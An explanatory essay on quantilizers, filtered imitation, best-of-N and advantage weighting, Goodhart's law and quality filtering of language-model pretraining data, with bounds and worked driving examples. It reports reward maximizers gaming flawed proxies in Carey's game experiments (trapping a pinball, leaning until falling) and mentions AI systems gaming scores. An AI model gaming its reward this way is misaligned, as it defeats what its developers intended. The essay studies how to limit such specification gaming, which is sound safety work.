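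AI safety researchers reached the same limit from a different starting point. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that pursues a goal without pushing it to the extreme. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the idea, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The operators care about avoiding a crash, but the goal leaves this out, so a system that maximizes the goal has no reason to avoid one.

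A quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, a utility function U to rank them, and a fraction q. It draws an action at random from the top q of D, so the probability of an action a is

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff, and 0 if it ranks below

Actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-ranked action that D ever produces.

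Quantilization is a formal version of satisficing, or settling for any result that is good enough. A satisficer may still do something extreme, because extreme actions are often good enough, and it could even meet its goal by building a maximizer. A quantilizer samples actions in proportion to D, so it rarely does things that people do very rarely, unless q is tiny.

### The guarantee

Let c(a) be the harm an action does in ways that U ignores. It can be any quantity that is never negative. Then

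Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The first line follows from the definition, and multiplying it by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the cost of imitating D.

If 1 in 1,000 human drives ends in a crash, an imitator that exactly reproduced the fastest tenth of drives would crash at most 1 time in 100. It would crash that often only if every drive that ended in a crash was among the fastest tenth. If crashes were unrelated to speed, the rate would stay at 1 in 1,000.

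The developer doesn't need to know what the harm is, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost. The proof doesn't depend on the ranking either, so the limit would be the same if a saboteur chose which tenth of the drives to keep. A single accident can also be arbitrarily severe, provided that the average cost under D is finite.

Among agents that respect this limit, the quantilizer gets the most utility. To guarantee that no possible cost rises more than 1/q-fold, an agent can't give any action a probability above D(a)/q, because a cost attached only to that action would then break the limit. The agent gets the most utility by giving the highest-utility action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

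### Filters, labels and best-of-N

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a quantilizer as an agent that ranks demonstrations by a proxy and imitates those in the top q. This is the same as filtered behavioral cloning, where the base distribution is the demonstrators' behavior, the utility is the score, and q is the selected fraction.

A filter that keeps the top share of web pages does the same with documents. The DCLM pipeline kept 1.6 percent of its tokens, so no kind of text could become more than about 63 times as common. Text that makes up one part in a million of the raw web could therefore make up at most about one part in 16,000 of the filtered data. But the limit is useless for a fault that affects 2 percent of the web, because text with that fault could fill the entire selection.

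Conditioning on a "good" label has the same limit. If a tenth of the demonstrations earn the label, even an action that always earns it becomes only ten times as common.

Developers also select after training, by drawing N answers from a model and returning the one that scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that this makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-10 and a top-tenth filter therefore have the same limit, a factor of ten, but best-of-10 selects less well within it because about 35 percent of the time none of its ten draws is from the top tenth.

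### Advantage weighting has no fixed cap

In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the density ratio, or how many times more often the trained policy takes an action than the demonstrators did, is

π*(a|s) / μ(a|s) = exp( A(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

This follows from the solution that Peng and colleagues derived. The ratio depends on how good the action looks and has no fixed upper bound.

For example, suppose that one driver in 100,000 takes an action with an estimated advantage of three minutes, and every other action has an advantage of zero. At β = 0.25, the action's weight is about 163,000, and the ideal AWR policy takes it 62 percent of the time, or 62,000 times as often as the drivers did. The method doesn't limit the harm if the estimate is wrong or if the action is dangerous in a way that the score doesn't measure.

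Peng and colleagues clip the weights to keep training stable, which also limits the ratio. With a maximum weight of 20, the ratio is at most 20 divided by the average weight in that situation, and the policy in the example takes the action only about 0.02 percent of the time. A known maximum advantage would also limit the ratio.

The three lanes from before, with advantages of +1, 0 and −1, show what each method gives up.

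| Policy | Left | Middle | Right | Average advantage | Highest density ratio | KL from the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.39 |
| AWR, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.36 | 0.23 |

The quantilizer gains slightly more with a lower maximum ratio, while AWR has a lower KL divergence. AWR also still uses every lane some of the time. The quantilizer never takes the right lane, which is a drawback if that lane had benefits other than speed.

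### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

To work out when quantilizing is the best choice, Carey split true performance into the score U and a hidden part I, which can be positive or negative. The demonstrations have to be adequate, meaning that the average of I among the demonstrators is at least −k for some known k. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated goal, but then has to show it in the demonstrations.

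If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden harm across all demonstrations and q is the fraction kept. Suppose the fastest tenth of the drives save 7 minutes through skill alone, and the average drive does hidden harm worth half a minute. The filtered imitator's guaranteed gain is then 7 − 0.5/0.1 = 2 minutes, compared with −0.5 minutes for plain imitation.

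Hidden benefits weaken this guarantee. A driver who stops to help at an accident does good that journey time doesn't measure, and a speed filter may remove every such drive. The 1/q bound limits how much more common bad behavior can become, but it doesn't stop good behavior from disappearing. If hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. With c worth one minute and q = 0.1, it falls by 9 minutes, from a gain of 2 to a possible loss of 7.

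Carey's theorems, which extend Taylor's, cover the other cases too.

| What the score may leave out | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, but only limited benefits | A quantilizer, with q depending on the numbers |
| Benefits of any size, but only limited harms | Full optimization or plain imitation, whichever is better |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Plain imitation |

The middle row fits a film recommender, where the worst hidden harm is perhaps a wasted evening. An optimizer can lose at most that much, so the developer might as well take the top-scoring film. In the last row, any departure from the demonstrators' behavior could do unlimited damage, because it must make some action more common and another less common, and the hidden part could make both changes harmful.

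In the first row, an agent has no guarantee if it ever does something no demonstrator does. Carey points out that this rules out many methods that add a score to an imitation term and then choose the single best action. When actions are continuous, any exact steering angle has probability zero under D, so always choosing one angle gives an infinite density ratio.

Deciding which row describes driving or writing requires a judgment about the world. An open-ended task with long-lasting effects probably belongs in the last row, where filtering has no guarantee. MIRI mentions a related weakness of quantilizers, that they do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of unnoticed good and half do 100 units of unnoticed harm. Unfiltered imitation would do no net good or harm on average, but a filter could happen to keep only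 the harmful half.

### Carey's three games

Carey tested this by filtering recordings of people playing three games. In each game, the score used for selection differed from the true goal.

| Game | Human runs | Score used for selection | True goal | What a reward maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
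| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played all the Mountain Car runs by hand and recorded the Hopper runs with a student volunteer. The pinball runs came from a public dataset. The experiments compared plain cloning, cloning of the top 50, 25, 10 and 1 percent, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the flawed score.

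The reinforcement learning agents earned high scores in all three games but did badly at the true goal. The filtered imitators outperformed them at that goal every time. Filtering clearly improved on plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Milder filters made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two games the filtered imitators did somewhat worse than the plain ones.

This is good evidence that imitation avoids the tricks a maximizer finds, but weak evidence that filtering adds any benefit. The amount of training data may explain much of the pattern. The top 1 percent is about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for learning the game.

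The results also don't follow the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the hidden part is never positive, so the quantilizer has a guarantee there, yet filtering didn't help. But a stricter filter didn't clearly raise the in-game score either, so the experiment hardly tested the guarantee. Hopper has no guarantee, but filtering worked there, probably because the people who did better on the proxy, leaning forward, also tended to do better at the true goal.

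The Hopper network wasn't strictly a quantilizer either. For each joint, it used the average of the movements it predicted instead of drawing one at random, and an average of human movements can be a movement that no human made.

### From the ideal distribution to a trained network

Carey notes that a trained network may fall short of the guarantee because the developer has only a sample of demonstrations from D and because the network only approximates the filtered distribution. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* includes such errors in its own bound. One term is the gain from a stricter filter, and a second covers the limited sample, mistakes in the value estimates and in imitation, and the unfamiliar situations that these mistakes lead to.

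A rough version for the drives is easy to write down. Let δ be the largest difference, over all events, between how likely the event is with the trained network in charge and how likely it is under the ideal filtered distribution. Then

crash rate of the network ≤ (crash rate of the demonstrators)/q + δ

With 1 crash per 1,000 drives, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1 percent plus 5 percent. The 5 percent comes from the network's errors, which no filter controls. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions is enough to produce a δ of that size, because about 5 percent of 500-decision drives will then contain an error. A smaller q raises the first term, and it usually raises δ too because fewer demonstrations remain to learn from.

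Filtered imitation also differs from a quantilizer because luck affects its rankings. Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by their expected utility, while a filter ranks recorded drives by how they turned out. In the swing-bridge example, keeping the fastest 1 percent of drives raised the shortcut's share from 10 to 88 percent. That ninefold rise is well under the limit of 100, so the limit on harm held, but the clone became slower instead of gaining the utility that a quantilizer should bring.

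Chance can break the limit on cost as well. Suppose half of all drives meet a long delay at a level crossing. Of the drivers without the delay, a fifth finish in the top tenth. Of the delayed drivers, only one in 1,000 does, by driving recklessly for the rest of the route. Nobody else drives recklessly. Reckless drives then make up 0.05 percent of all drives and about 0.5 percent of the kept ones, a tenfold rise. But every example the clone has of driving after a delay is reckless. If its input reveals the delay, it will drive recklessly whenever it is delayed, which is on half of its trips, or 1,000 times as often as people do.

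A true quantilizer avoids this problem because it selects a whole policy before the crossing gates go up or down. Carey notes that in a task with many steps, the quantilizer's "action" is that whole policy. A cloned network chooses again at each step, and the kept drives may include few examples of the situations it faces. The limit of 1/q carries over to a perfect clone if chance plays no part once the drive starts and the developer keeps at least a share q of the drives from each starting situation, but neither condition is likely to hold in real traffic.

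For tasks with many steps, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a different guarantee for an agent whose observed reward is sometimes false. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8 and five of them have a true reward of zero, the agent's long-run average true reward is at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. An agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward might end up in one of the five. The randomizing agent needs no human demonstrations, but the false states have to be a small fraction of those above the threshold.

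### A multiple of what?

Even a perfect quantilizer can multiply the harm that people already do. If people use their phones on 1 percent of drives, a filter that keeps the top tenth of drives could raise that share to 10 percent. If they use them on 10 percent of drives, every drive the filter keeps could include phone use. The guarantee is therefore useful only for harms rare enough among the demonstrators that they would still be acceptable if multiplied by 1/q.

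A crash rate that is acceptable for one drive may be too high for a fleet. At 1 crash per 100 drives, 100 independent drives have a 63 percent chance of at least one crash. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, makes this point about language models. At billions of queries a day, they will produce even their rare worst behavior. Suppose people would give a disastrous answer once in a billion times. At a billion queries a day, imitating them would produce an average of one such answer a day, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could produce ten.

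This calculation assumes that the harms add up. If harm comes from a combination of choices, and the agent quantilizes each choice separately, the limits multiply, so two choices at q = 0.1 allow a hundredfold rise in expected harm.

The base distribution may also differ from what people do. Someone who draws many answers from a trained model and keeps the best is quantilizing over the model's estimate of human behavior. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as closely related to penalizing drift from a base model, and both methods share a weakness when that model is an imitator. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.005 to an action people never take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it half the time. A filter on recorded demonstrations can't select that action, because no recording contains it.

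### Objections to quantilizers

One objection is that if the only way to score well is to do harm, any filter will choose harmful behavior, though the fault is then in the score. Even with a better score, q may be so large that it lets in too much mediocre behavior, or so small that it keeps little besides the exploits at the very top. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from gaming their reward, lists quantilization as a possible remedy when the distribution of returns is reliable, but similarly warns that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

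One suggested fix is to choose among actions that score within some margin of the best, instead of among the top share of actions, but this gives up the guarantee. If the fastest of the 1,000 drives took 17 minutes, only two or three drives are likely to come within 10 percent of that. Cloning those could make a behavior about 400 times as common, and they are the drives most likely to have involved dangerous speeding.

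Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), doubts that quantilizing adds much to a model that already imitates people. Selecting harder makes the output more capable but also moves it further from what people ordinarily do, so capability and danger rise together. Even a modest amount of selection, such as taking the best of 100 samples, requires 100 times as much computation as generating one.

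A commenter replies that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't imitate at all, and that a base distribution that was never safe is a bigger worry than the filter. The commenter also suggests training a second model on filtered data, so that the selection happens once instead of at every use. A developer who filters demonstrations before training already does this.

A more radical objection is that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a very short output. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies. A strategy that takes n bits to write down makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of them, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer could choose from a fixed, numbered list of random strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of these is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the optimizer needs about n bits to name one. Apart from a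 constant, a q-quantilizer is therefore as capable as an optimizer that can output log₂(1/q) bits. Safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful system by restricting its output, and had mostly found that unsatisfactory.

The argument holds for random strategies, where a useful quantilizer needs an extremely small q. Almost all random motor signals make a robot twitch on the floor, and hardly any make coffee. The argument is much weaker when the base distribution is human behavior. If people who operate the robot by remote control make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 will make it every time, provided successful attempts score higher than failed ones. This quantilizer is still equivalent to an optimizer with two bits of output, but those bits only pick one of four human attempts and can't specify a plan that no human would have tried. With q = 0.1, the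 optimizer has 3.3 bits and picks one of ten attempts.

The objection regains some force when a trained imitator replaces the people. Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized imitator that considers every possible program for predicting what people will do and gives shorter programs more weight. After an unprecedented event, it assigns a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to people starting to maximize reward, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe that possibility. Δ is small if the event and the goal are simple. A quantilizer with q below that probability could then choose only reward-maximizing behavior, even if the real people would never behave that way.

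LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers can carry out the filtering step exactly, by sorting the demonstrations and cutting the list. The limit of 1/q holds for the remaining demonstrations, but a network trained on them may still encounter a situation they barely cover, such as a level crossing.

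## When does selection become optimization against a proxy?

The 1/q limit holds for any score, good or bad, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a stricter filter will bring better demonstrations or only higher scores. That depends on the kind of errors in the score.

Journey time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for good driving. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone selects on it. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

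### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who can't observe the real goal, sets a threshold on a metric, and allows everything that reaches it. A filter on demonstrations does the same. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise along with quality, as when green lights put mediocre drivers among the fastest. No inexact measure avoids it.

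In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extreme. Skill may explain most of the difference between a 32-minute drive and a 28-minute one, but speeding may explain most of the difference between 20 minutes and 17. This can happen because the developer fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, where the factors it left out were too small to notice. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built to measure.

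Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who changes students' marks. Editing recordings can cause it, though sorting a fixed set of them can't. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had web pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style, the pages scored higher but contained no more information.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the score for their own ends, for example by buying GitHub stars. This can affect future web pages, but not recordings made before anyone used the score. AI systems could also game a score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) argues that this was unlikely in its own experiments because the models were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

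### How far a filter moves the data

The KL divergence gives a simple measure of selection strength. A filter that keeps the top fraction q raises the probability of everything it keeps from D(x) to D(x)/q, so

KL(filtered‖D) = Σ (D(x)/q) · ln( (D(x)/q) / D(x) ) = ln(1/q)

where the sum runs over the demonstrations kept. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Keeping half the data moves the distribution 0.7 nats from D, keeping a tenth moves it 2.3, and keeping a hundredth moves it 4.6. Successive filters add up: keeping the top tenth of a top tenth also comes to 4.6 nats. A soft filter, which lets some low-scoring examples through at random, moves the data by less than ln(1/q), and discarding 90 percent purely at random doesn't move it at all.

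If scores are normally distributed, the benefit of selection grows roughly with the square root of the number of nats, while the most that selection can multiply a hidden harm grows exponentially. Going from 2.3 to 4.6 nats raises the average score of the kept demonstrations from 1.75 to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, but it also raises the maximum hidden harm from 10 to 100 times the demonstrators' level.

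### A filter that became too strict

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, by Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI, tested how a quality filter's strictness affects a language model trained on the filtered text. Gao rebuilt GPT-3's soft filter using a classifier that separates OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages popular on Reddit, from raw Common Crawl. Six settings of the filter discarded between 41 and 93 percent of documents. To keep the training sets the same size, Gao processed more of Common Crawl at stricter settings, collecting 40 gigabytes of filtered text each time. The strictest setting shifted the data's distribution by at most 2.7 nats, while GPT-3's original filter, which discarded about 98.7 percent of documents, could have shifted it by up to 4.3 nats.

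Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose as the filter tightened, then fell. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the models scored near chance or the results varied too much. On most of the others, accuracy also rose and then fell, though the turning points differed. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for differences between training runs, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

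Gao suspected that the strict filters were keeping pages that superficially resembled Reddit-linked pages and discarding good text of other kinds. Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from Reddit-linked pages and applied it to each filtered set. The share of book-like documents stayed level until the filter discarded about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. It should have risen if the filter had favored good writing in general, because junk text doesn't resemble books. The share of text resembling medical abstracts dropped even sooner. Scores on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that resembles the book collection, also fell, but only after the filter had discarded about another 20 percent of documents.

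This check is suggestive, but the second classifier can only label a document as a book or a Reddit-linked page. Replacing junk with Reddit-like pages could therefore lower the book share even if the filter kept books at the usual rate.

Extremal Goodhart explains the fall in accuracy better than regressional Goodhart, to which Gao tentatively attributed it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart, where the error is independent, bell-shaped noise, a higher threshold still raises the expected value of the goal, though by less than it raises the score, so noise of that kind doesn't explain the fall. Near the bottom of the ranking, the classifier usefully separates readable text from junk, but near the top it separates Reddit-like text from other good text, which isn't useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as optimizing so hard that the result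 is no longer typical.

Performance could also fall because the selected documents are less varied, even if the score judged every document correctly. A model learns less from the thousandth good film review than from the first good medical abstract, but a score that rates each document separately can't account for this.

### What later studies changed

*Organize the Web* (2025) supports Gao's view that a quality filter is partly a filter on subject matter. The researchers measured the mixture of topics and formats that each of two classifiers selected, then drew documents at random in the same proportions, ignoring the classifier's scores within each group. This mixture alone reproduced 73 to 84 percent of the benefit of filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, depending on the measure, and 35 to 56 percent for DCLM's classifier. The change of subject matter mostly helped in these experiments,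 so whether losing whole kinds of text is a fault depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) made that choice explicit. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In more than 500 training runs, it needed less than half as much computation as DCLM's selection to reach the same performance. The best share to keep grew with the computing budget, from the top 3 percent (3.5 nats) at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to the top 30 percent (1.2 nats) at 10²³. The models weren't repeating data, so a shortage of text doesn't explain this pattern.

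Gao's models used about 10²⁰ operations, assuming the 2,048-token passages usual for that design. At the same budget, the benchmark-based filter worked best at a setting more than twice as strict as Gao's strictest, on text that had already had basic cleaning. The early downturn in Gao's results therefore probably came more from the Reddit-based score than from strict filtering in general. This is consistent with the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, where accuracy kept rising as the filters tightened with every trusted set except the mathematical one.

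But these studies judged the filters mostly by benchmarks, which are also proxies. When the benchmark-based filter targeted ten standard tests, the models did very well on those tests but lost some broader ability. When it targeted 39 other tests, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. Targeting many different tests seems to make the score a better proxy for general ability.

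Mohri and colleagues found that a strict filter can also fail by leaving a large model too little text. This can't explain Gao's curve, because every model in that study had the same amount of text. A developer who gets poor results from a strict filter should check whether the scoring is bad or there is too little text, because better scoring would fix only the first problem.

### Why the tails decide

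Suppose the score is

U = V + X

where V is true quality and X is an error independent of it. What happens under very strict selection depends on the tails of V and X, or how quickly extreme values become rare.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved two results about keeping everything that scores above a threshold t. Here is how they apply to a filter as the fraction it selects shrinks toward zero.

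- If large errors become rare very quickly, as they do on a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the kept demonstrations grows without limit.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, then the average quality of the kept demonstrations returns to that of the unfiltered data.

On a bell curve, a value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 110 times rarer than one more than 4 above it. Two moderately large values are much more likely than one enormous value, so a demonstration with an extreme score usually has both good quality and a favorable error. If the error has a heavy tail, going from 4 to 5 might make a value only twice as rare, and an extreme score most likely comes from a huge error on a demonstration of ordinary quality.

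A faulty clock has much the same effect. Suppose a developer has a million recorded drives, and luck again accounts for half the variance in journey time. In one recording in 1,000, the clock failed and logged a random time under five minutes. The table shows the average skill of the drivers kept, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Share kept | Clocks all work | One clock in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
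| 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| 0.2% | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

The clock fault is almost undetectable in the results when we keep 10 percent of drives, but when we keep only 0.1 percent, every drive kept is a clock failure and the drivers are no better than average. Journey times can't fall below zero, so these errors aren't strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues note that real errors can behave like heavy-tailed ones over the range that matters.

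They suggest that in reinforcement learning, a developer can prevent this failure by using a score with an upper limit. An upper limit helps less with a filter, which uses only the ranking. Squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged, so the filter keeps the same demonstrations. Capping the scores does help, because all demonstrations above the cap tie and the filter has to choose among them at random.

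*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The clock failures are an example of the weak form, since the filter ends up selecting ordinary drivers. Selecting too hard would be harmful if the clocks failed mainly in reckless drivers' cars.

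Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real scores seem to violate it. In one of their examples, the errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they affect only demonstrations within one standard deviation of average quality, so the score measures excellent demonstrations perfectly. Strict selection still fails because ordinary demonstrations with large errors greatly outnumber excellent ones at the top of the ranking.

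They also examined two models that score language-model answers, and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. If the errors in a score are thin-tailed and independent of quality, selecting harder shouldn't make answers worse, but earlier experiments had found that optimizing for such scores eventually did. They suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that the same features that wrongly raise the score also make the answer bad. Speeding, for example, improves a driver's journey time but makes the driving more dangerous. A developer should therefore worry less about random errors than about traits that raise the score and do harm.

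### Choosing q when some harm is hidden

The 1/q limit lets a developer choose q without knowing what those traits are. Suppose the score measures quality perfectly except for a hidden harm that lowers the quality of the average demonstration by 0.01 standard deviations. Filtering can increase that reduction to at most 0.01/q. The gain from filtering is the average of the top fraction q of a bell curve.

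| Share kept | Gain | Worst-case hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.020 | 0.778 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.100 | 1.655 |
| 3% | 2.268 | 0.333 | 1.935 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 1.000 | 1.665 |
| 0.1% | 3.367 | 10.000 | −6.633 |

The guarantee is best when the share kept, q, is about 2.6 percent. Keeping a little more weakens the guarantee only slightly, but keeping much less can be disastrous, so a larger q is safer when the developer is unsure. If luck accounts for half the variance in the score, the gain shrinks and the best q rises to about 3.6 percent.

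The result depends heavily on the size of the hidden harm. For the thousand drives, one standard deviation is 4 minutes, so an average harm of 0.01 standard deviations is only 2.4 seconds per drive. If one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash and the developer considers a crash as bad as losing a whole day, the average harm is 1.44 minutes, or 0.36 standard deviations. Keeping about 47 percent of the drives then gives the best guarantee, a net value of only 0.08 standard deviations.

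These numbers are worst-case bounds rather than forecasts. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.01, and the strictest filter in the table has a net gain of about 3.36 instead of −6.6. The calculation assumes that the score leaves out harms but no benefits, that the gain follows a bell curve even at its upper end, and that the trained network reproduces the filtered data accurately.

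### How much selection, and against what

No value of q separates imitation from optimization. Keeping 90 percent of the data already shifts it 0.1 nats toward whatever the score rewards, and keeping 1 percent shifts it further. A more useful boundary is the point where a stricter filter still raises the score but no longer raises the quality the developer wanted. This point depends on the score. Filtering with Gao's classifier reached it before removing 93 percent of documents, while a score closer to the tests allowed much stricter selection.

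ln(1/q) also leaves out some of the selection. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that developers usually try many filters, train a model on each selection, and keep the filter whose model does best on benchmarks. DCLM's trusted set came from a search like this. Each trial selects for benchmark performance, even though q for the final filter may look modest.

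### Safeguards

The mildest safeguard is to cut the worst demonstrations instead of keeping only the best. Discarding the bottom half can at most double the rate of a hidden harm, and proxies tend to be more reliable at the bottom, where failures such as gibberish or a car crash are easy to recognize. However, the gain is less than half that of keeping the top tenth. A developer who can train on only a tenth of the data can still cut the bottom half and then sample at random from the rest.

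Using several scores helps if they make different mistakes. If two scores each have as much independent error as there is variation in quality, ranking by their average instead of by one score raises the mean quality of the top tenth from 1.24 to 1.43 standard deviations above the overall mean. But averaging is a poor defense against extreme errors. Suppose each car has two clocks, and on one 30-minute drive a clock fails and logs 2 minutes. The average is 16 minutes, which is shorter than almost any real drive. Using the longer of the two times is much safer, because a bad recording gets through only if both clocks fail, which happens about once in a million drives.

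Developers of language models more often mix the selections of two filters. *SmolLM2* (2025) settled on 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM, which nearly matched FineWeb-Edu alone on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) got its best average on general tasks by mixing its own educational selection equally with DCLM text, although it trained each mixture only once. Mixing restores kinds of text that one filter misses, but it doesn't remove text that either filter wrongly accepts, as requiring a document to pass both would. The filters may also share a bias. All three educational classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested preferred Wikipedia's style, so combining them would not remove that preference.

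A human audit can find faults that every automatic score misses. The developer draws random samples at several values of q and has people grade them without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising as q shrinks but the grades don't, the filter is too strict. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) presents a related method that stops training early and provably avoids the drop in true reward.

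Audits often miss rare harms. If 1 percent of the kept drives contain a dangerous maneuver, a sample of 100 drives will include none of them 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 will include none about 5 percent of the time. The audit also has to stay separate from the design of the filter, because a developer who keeps adjusting the filter until the graders approve has made their approval another proxy. For pretraining text, graders are better at spotting harmful documents than at predicting which ones will help a model learn, so the developer also needs tests that weren't used to choose the filter.

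Repeated selection on the same score needs the most caution. A developer might clone the fastest tenth of drives, let the clone drive, and repeat this twice more. Each round looks like a mild filter, but the three together amount to 6.9 nats of selection and can make a hidden harm up to 1,000 times as common, even if every clone is perfect.

Repeated rounds of selection can be useful, so a complete ban would go too far. Nait Saada and colleagues used one filter's selection to train a second classifier, and the second selection produced a better model. They applied the second classifier to the original web and kept the top 1 percent, so the strictness of the two rounds did not multiply and the total was 4.6 nats. A developer who wants another round can do the same, or count the nats from every round and repeat the audit each time.

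## Which definition of "human-bounded" survives selection?

However strict a filter is, it keeps only drives that people really drove. Whether a system trained on those drives is human-bounded depends on which of at least three definitions of the term we use. Let x be a piece of behavior, such as a whole drive, with probability D(x) among the demonstrators and π(x) under the trained system.

- Support: the system does only what some person might do in that situation, so π(x) = 0 wherever D(x) = 0.
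- Bounded density ratio: the system does nothing more than c times as often as people do, so π(x) ≤ c · D(x) for every x.
- Typicality: the system's behavior looks like an ordinary sample of human behavior.

A perfect clone of the fastest tenth of drives meets the first definition, because filtering adds no new drives. It meets the second with c = 1/q = 10, which is the quantilizer's limit. It fails the third because the developer deliberately chose drives that are faster than ordinary ones.

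A judge could quickly tell the clone from a person. Suppose the filter keeps the fastest tenth of human drives, and the judge sees one drive that is equally likely to come from a person or the clone. If the judge guesses "clone" whenever the drive beats the filter's cutoff time, the guess is right for every clone drive and nine in ten human drives, or 95 percent of the time overall. With q = 0.5, the judge is right 75 percent of the time. Seeing more drives makes the judge more accurate, since ten human drives in a row would all beat the top-tenth cutoff only once in ten billion tries.

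A bounded ratio implies support, because a system that does each thing at most c times as often as people do will never do what people never do. Passing for human guarantees neither. If people do something once in a billion drives and a system does it once in 10,000, the ratio is 100,000, but a judge who watches a few hundred drives will probably notice nothing. Cohen and colleagues proved a related result about total variation distance, which determines how often the best possible judge can correctly tell the system from a person. If a system maximizes a score and the developer limits only this distance, only the highest-scoring actions become more common. This holds even when the distance is measured from trustworthy people rather than from an imperfect model of them.

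### Support excludes very little

The human-support definition doesn't limit how often a system can repeat a behavior. A system that drove the wrong way down a motorway on every trip would still be within human support, because some people have done so.

For language models, the definition excludes even less. The network gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. An exponential is never zero, so every token always has some chance of coming next, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Every string therefore has some probability. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of the implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3 percent, a 500-token passage would avoid them all about once in 4 million tries.

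The developer wants the support of the human distribution rather than the model's, but nobody can observe it directly. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as the true distribution of human text with a little probability spread over words that no writer would use in that context. On this view, the common practice of cutting off unlikely words before sampling is a guess at which words are in the human support. The paper recommends cutting a word only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and compared with the alternatives.

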